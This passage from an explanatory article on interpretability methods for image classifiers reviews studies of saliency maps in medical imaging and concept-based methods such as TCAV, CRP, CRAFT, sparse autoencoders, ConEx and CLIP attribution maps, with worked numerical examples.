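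Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, compared with no explanation, in cases where a poor map accompanied a correct diagnosis or a convincing map accompanied a wrong one. When the AI was wrong, people did 6.2 points better with maps than with written explanations, which they tended to trust too much. On average, they still ranked maps last, slightly below no explanation.

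Highlighting can increase trust even when no network produced it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University gave 220 physicians advice from a simulated AI program, with explanations that radiologists had prepared. Some physicians saw boxes around the abnormal areas, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease. When the advice was correct, accuracy was 92.8 per cent with boxes and 85.3 per cent with comparison X-rays. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6 per cent with boxes and 26.1 per cent with comparison X-rays, a difference that was not significant. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted advice more quickly, whether or not it was correct. The boxes were designed to be plausible, but they could not be faithful because there was no network to explain.

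A map that correctly exposes a shortcut doesn't always help either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with an ordinary model and its explanations. Other clinicians received advice from deliberately biased models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this did not restore the clinicians' accuracy. Unlike the students in the husky experiment, who were asked how the classifier worked, clinicians making a diagnosis may not consider that question.

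*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, mostly saliency maps. Trust or confidence increased in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Of the 34 that measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported a benefit, but the more rigorous studies of maps usually found little or none. In one, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI's answers and 88.5 per cent when they also had SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. In another, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps during real work and did not change their diagnoses.

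Small studies can look more impressive. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with Grad-CAM. But the radiologists had already seen the same images without maps, as had the students in the husky experiment.

### Using maps to look again

Doctors can reasonably use a map as a prompt to look again at part of an X-ray. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (2026), doctors found the maps useful for locating single abnormalities. A second look takes little time. In Kayser and colleagues' study, people spent 39.6 seconds on an X-ray with a map and 36.0 seconds without one. The doctor can then judge the finding from the X-ray itself, so the map doesn't have to be a complete explanation. However, a doctor who concentrates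 on the bright area may miss something elsewhere.

Hospitals and developers can also check many maps for gross errors, such as repeated bright spots on side markers, and then edit the X-rays to test whether the model relies on those features, as DeGrave and colleagues did. This can reveal some shortcuts before a model reaches patients, but maps that mostly highlight the lungs don't show that the model is sound. Experts often disagree with individual maps. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), radiographers qualified to interpret X-rays disagreed with the map 45.8 per cent of the time and agreed with it perfectly 22.2 per cent of the time. Their disagreement could point to a bad map, a bad model or a useful sign in the X-ray that the radiographers had overlooked.

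When the only goal is to locate disease, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network on radiologists' markings. Networks trained this way did better than every saliency method on both of their datasets. Such a network produces an outline that a doctor can check directly against the X-ray, but the outline does not explain how a separate classifier reached its diagnosis. The networks in the breast MRI study and in most of the experiments here learned only from labels for whole images, partly because radiologists need a long time to draw outlines.

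## Maps drawn for one concept at a time

Several methods try to identify the concept behind a model's answer, which an ordinary saliency map does not show. They look for a pattern in a layer's activations (the numbers the layer passes on) that corresponds to one concept, and measure how much that pattern affects the answer. Most then draw a separate saliency map for each concept.

### A direction for stripes

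Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") alongside the caption experiment. It produces a number for a whole class instead of a map. To find out whether stripes matter to the answer "zebra", a user collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. In one case, 30 pictures of a concept were enough. The user runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and records the activations $f(x)$ for each picture $x$. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side.

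The next step measures how the zebra logit changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $h$ is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Suppose the layer has only two numbers and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the gradient for one zebra picture is $(2, 1)$, then $S = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. If the gradient for another is $(1, -1)$, then $S = 0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$. The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures with positive $S$, so it is 0.5 for these two, even though the first effect is ten times as large as the second.

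Even a random set of pictures produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard a concept if its scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. In one widely used network, this check removed a false result that dots were important for zebras but kept the result for stripes. The method also linked red to fire engines, arms to dumbbells and the concept "female" to aprons.

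Kim and colleagues also tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 (none) to level 4. At level 4, the scores agreed with the signs doctors use. At level 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 had a fairly high score. The model often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

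This gave the doctor a specific concept to question, but the score doesn't fully explain the mistake. It means the aneurysms tend to raise the logit for level 1, which on its own would make "level 2" less likely. They could cause the mistake only if they raised the logit for level 2 even more.

### When the examples contain something else

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) object that TCAV finds correlations between activations and concepts but can't show that a concept drives the model's decisions. This objection is a little unfair, because $S(x)$ is a derivative of the network's own output. The weak point is the direction $v$, which depends on whatever the example pictures have in common.

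Suppose one of the layer's two numbers measures stripes and the other measures grass, and all the striped examples show animals on grass. The classifier might then find the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$. If the network recognises zebras only by the grass, the gradient is $(0, 1)$ and $S = 0.71$ for every zebra picture. The TCAV score for stripes is then 1, the highest possible, although the network doesn't use the layer's information about stripes to recognise zebras. Repeating the test with new random pictures wouldn't correct the score, because the striped examples would still contain grass.

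Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much a concept activation vector depends on the example images used to compute it. They computed vectors for 32 concepts in a scene-recognition network, using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Both sets of vectors were good at separating pictures that contained the concept from pictures that didn't, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the two vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles on average, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.087. For "rock" the similarity was −0.024.

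The explanations from other concept methods also depended on which collection of example pictures was used. One simple method predicts the network's answers from the objects in a picture. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used ADE20k, and by plaything and road when it used Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples similar to the network's training pictures.

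They also question whether networks can be using some of these concepts. One explanation of "bathroom" consisted of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder for a classifier to learn from a network's activations than "bathroom". A network that is worse at recognising bathtubs than bathrooms probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by first finding the bathtub. On a measure adjusted for how common each label is, the median score was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for scenes.

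### Splitting one map into many

Concept relevance propagation, or CRP, starts from the network's own parts instead of a user's examples. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built it on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which several of them had helped to develop. CRP passes the score back through the network as LRP does, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance of one feature map, or channel, $c$:

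$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_{jc}\,R_j$$

Here $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise.

For the small network in the LRP example, CRP draws one map for each of the two neurons. The first map gives 6 to the copyright tag and 2 to the horse, and the second gives 0 to the tag and 2 to the horse. Their sum is the ordinary map, with 6 for the tag and 4 for the horse.

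To show what a channel responds to, CRP displays the pictures in which that channel was most relevant to the model's answer, cropped to the relevant part. It selects pictures by relevance rather than by activation, the usual criterion, because a channel can be very active and contribute nothing to the answer.

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary map was brightest on the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) split this map into channels that Achtibat and colleagues named "red spot", "black eyes", "dots" and "elongated dots and stripes". Dots on the body contributed the most. CRP can also trace a channel back to channels in earlier layers. For a bee-eater, a colourful bird, it traced an "animal on branch" channel to patterns such as horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

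People named the channels by looking at example pictures, and some channels don't fit a single name. One channel responded to watermarks on photographs of safes, but the network also used it for a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so "watermark detector" would be too narrow a name. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another, and found that the watermark helped the network recognise the safe but was not decisive.

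Four other channels responded to buttons and keys. In pictures of remote controls, the channels for round buttons counted in favour of the answer "remote control" and a channel for keyboard layouts counted against it. The fourth, channel 446, was active but received no relevance, because the network mainly used it to recognise typewriter keyboards. This looks like a concept that can be read from a network but is not used for a particular answer. However, the evidence comes from LRP's own scores, and switching off channel 446 would have been a more direct test.

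Achtibat and colleagues also tested CRP on people recruited online, with 25 for each type of explanation. They trained one network to use a thick black border around the picture and another that didn't use it. Participants saw explanations for pictures with the border and said whether the border had affected the network's answer.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
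|---|---|---|
| CRP maps with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants clearly did best with CRP, although they found it the least clear. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident and the least accurate. But the researchers had told participants which feature to look for, and that feature, a border, has a fixed place and an obvious name. So the result doesn't show that people could use CRP to find an unknown shortcut, or to tell colour from shape when both belong to the same pixels.

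### Concepts from crops

CRP treats each channel as a concept, but a network can spread one concept over many channels. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for combinations of channels instead. Their method takes all the pictures that a network assigns to a class, including the ones it gets wrong, and cuts out random crops. It records the activations for each crop in a table $A$ and splits the table into two smaller ones without negative numbers:

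$$A \approx U W^{T}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, represented as a direction in the layer, and $U$ lists how much of each concept every crop contains. For example, if the concepts are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 2, 0)$, a crop with activations $(3, 4, 3)$ contains 3 units of the first and 2 of the second. A person then looks at the crops that contain the most of each concept and names the concept. If the crops seem to mix several things, CRAFT can split the concept using an earlier layer.

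To measure each concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the resulting variation in the output that involves that concept, alone or in combination with others. If the output is three times the first random number plus the second, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. This tests whether the network uses a concept, whereas reading the concept from the activations doesn't. But changing concepts independently may produce activations that no real picture would, just as deleting pixels produces unrealistic pictures.

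CRAFT can also use Grad-CAM or another attribution method to draw a map for each concept. In one example, a network labelled a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts seemed to be dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow. An ordinary map of the same picture didn't reveal this.

Fel and colleagues repeated the three tasks in which people studied a network's answers and then predicted its answers to new pictures. A score of 1 again means that people given explanations did as well as people without them. ACE is an earlier method that finds concepts by grouping similar image segments.

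| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary saliency map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped most with the wolves, where ordinary maps already worked well. Its advantage on the leaves was small. The foxes were the best test of whether concepts supply what ordinary maps lack, but people who saw CRAFT's concepts did worse on them than people who saw no explanation. Either the concepts didn't capture the difference the network used, or there was no simple rule to find.

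People found the concepts fairly coherent. They saw five image crops from the same class, four showing one concept and one showing another. The 36 experts picked the odd one out 70 per cent of the time and the 37 other participants 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

### Thousands of features without names

Sparse autoencoders extract far more concepts. Stevens and colleagues trained one on CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. It took the 768 activations for a patch of a picture, $x$, and turned them into 24,576 features, $f$, from which it had to rebuild the original activations:

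$$f = \max\big(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training reduces the error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the size of the features. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any given patch, and researchers hope that each nonzero feature stands for one concept.

A researcher can test a feature by changing its value from $f_k$ to $f_k'$ and passing the altered activations through the rest of the network:

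$$x' = x + (f_k' - f_k)\,w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the feature's column in $W_{\text{dec}}$. When Stevens and colleagues reduced a feature that they called "blue feathers", the answer for a photograph of a blue jay changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another model, suppressing a "sand" feature changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the rest of the picture largely unaffected.

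These interventions show that the features affect the output, but not that their names are right. A feature for "blue with black bars" might have produced the same change from blue jay to nutcracker. A few pictures can be misleading, as Stevens and colleagues show with a feature in DINOv2, a model trained only on images. The feature responded to pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most showed lamps. Their evidence consists of selected examples, so it doesn't show how many of the 24,576 features have a clear meaning.

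Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested features more systematically in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They first matched each concept that people had labelled, such as a striped belly, to the features that were active in pictures with that label. They then checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected between pairs of artificial pictures that differed in only one property, such as a bird with a plain belly in one and a striped belly in the other. Their measure was the only one they compared that reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger autoencoders matched the labels better but tended to respond less well to the edits, so a feature can match a human label well without representing the concept.

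A concept may be split over several features, such as one for stripes and another for bellies. Features can also merge concepts that often occur together. Some features have no clear location, and *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the pictures that activate these features most may not explain them.

A map can show exactly where a feature is active without showing what the feature represents. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found pairs of features that were active in the same regions of nearly identical pictures, although one represented the presence of a pattern and the other its density. To tell them apart, the researchers strengthened or weakened a feature and used a second network to turn the altered activations back into a picture. The change in the picture showed what the feature represented.

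They also measured how well words can describe features. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model, wrote a description of each feature based on the pictures that activated it most. It then used only the description to decide which of two similar new pictures would activate the feature more. It was right 59 to 63 per cent of the time for birds and cars, where guessing would give 50. When it was given pictures that activated the feature strongly and weakly instead of the description, it was right 68 to 73 per cent of the time, and adding the altered pictures raised this by one or two points. Gu and colleagues note that many features are hard for people to describe. A network can rely on such a feature, and a map can show where it is active, even if no one has a word for it.

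Long lists of concepts are hard to use even when every concept has a name. In a study of 125 people by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants recognised 72 per cent of the concepts in a picture when they had to look for 8, but 57 per cent when they had to look for 32. Most wanted explanations with no more than 32 concepts. People who saw explanations with 8 concepts predicted the model's answers correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw only example pictures.

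### Concepts chosen by a language model

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) avoids unnamed features by naming concepts before looking for them in images. GPT-4o, a language model, lists visual properties for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. An image-segmentation program then searches photographs for these properties and outlines any it finds. ConEx keeps a concept if the program finds it in at least 15 per cent of the class's pictures. It also requires the concepts to cover enough of the object. This produced 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

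For each concept, ConEx averages the network's activations for 100 outlined examples and subtracts the average for 100 segments showing other concepts. The result is a direction, as in TCAV. ConEx marks where a new picture's activations match the direction and multiplies these scores by relevance scores from LRP. An area is therefore bright only if the concept seems to be present and LRP also considers it relevant. Finally, ConEx blanks out the area and measures the relative fall in the class's probability:

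$$w_k = \frac{p(x) - p(x \text{ without } k)}{p(x)}$$

It uses these weights to combine the maps for all the concepts into one. So far it can draw maps only for convolutional networks.

ConEx did slightly better than the best competing method on deletion and insertion tests. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its deletion score was 8.5 per cent, compared with 9.5 for the next best method and 12.7 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). This is partly by design, since ConEx sets its weights using a small deletion test. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, ConEx got the highest scores for including the important parts and leaving out the others.

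In a test, 58 people saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five sets of examples. They were right 72 per cent of the time with ConEx and 58 per cent with ACE. This shows that ConEx's concepts are easy to recognise, but it doesn't show that the network uses them.

The way ConEx chooses its concepts could hide a shortcut. A faithful map has to show any spurious correlation that the network relies on, but Elisha and colleagues count leaving these out as a strength. They suggest that explanations based on concepts people recognise may reduce the influence of such correlations. If a network tells gulls from crows by the sky, a language model would probably still list the gull's beak, wings and feathers rather than the sky, and the requirement to cover the object also favours parts of the bird. ConEx could then divide the credit among concepts that the network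 ignores. A language model would be just as unlikely to list a photographer's copyright tag as a property of horses.

### Maps for things that are not in the picture

Models such as CLIP accept any phrase, so a user can type "dog" and get a map for dogs without collecting examples. But the maps can highlight something even when the named object is absent. In one example from *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026), maps for "sheep" highlighted the animals in a photograph of a horse and a dog.

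CLIP turns the picture and the phrase into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores how well they match. Phrases with related meanings have similar embeddings, so part of the embedding for "sheep" points in the same direction as the one for "dog". If $\theta$ is the angle between them, and the map depends linearly on the phrase's embedding, then

$$V_{\text{sheep}} = \cos\theta\; V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\text{rest}}$$

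where $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the map for the part of "sheep" that has nothing in common with "dog". Bilgiç and colleagues compared the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found an average cosine of 0.59. No pair had a cosine below 0.09. With a cosine of 0.6, a region that scores 10 for "dog" starts with a score of 6 for "sheep". The remaining part may cancel this, so the formula doesn't prove that the region will look bright. The linear relationship is also only approximate for some methods.

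Maps for objects that are absent from a picture can match the outlines of the objects in it almost as well as maps for objects that are present. Researchers tested nine combinations of model and attribution method on pictures with outlined objects, using prompts for both present and absent objects. The average score for agreement with the outlines was 48.2 for present objects and 40.1 for absent ones. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, the scores were 65.7 and 59.5.

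Their remedy removes the shared part of the prompt. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, lists 40 concepts related to the target: things that look similar, things that often appear with it, and broader and narrower terms. The method selects the most relevant of these and subtracts the part of the prompt's embedding that they can account for. If $a$ is that embedding and the columns of $D$ are the embeddings of the selected concepts, what remains is

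$$r = a - D(D^{T}D)^{-1}D^{T}a$$

and the attribution method uses $r$ to draw the map.

The correction widened the gap between present and absent objects, mainly by raising the average score for present ones from 48.2 to 51.6. The score for absent ones hardly changed, from 40.1 to 40.3. In a study with 200 people, participants were better at telling which class a map was for when it had been corrected.

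The map for "sheep" may highlight a dog because the dog's pixels raise the model's score for "sheep", since a dog looks more like a sheep than grass does. The map would then be faithful to the model, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model had found a sheep. The corrected map is easier to interpret, but it explains the score for an altered prompt. The original score still includes everything that sheep and dogs have in common.
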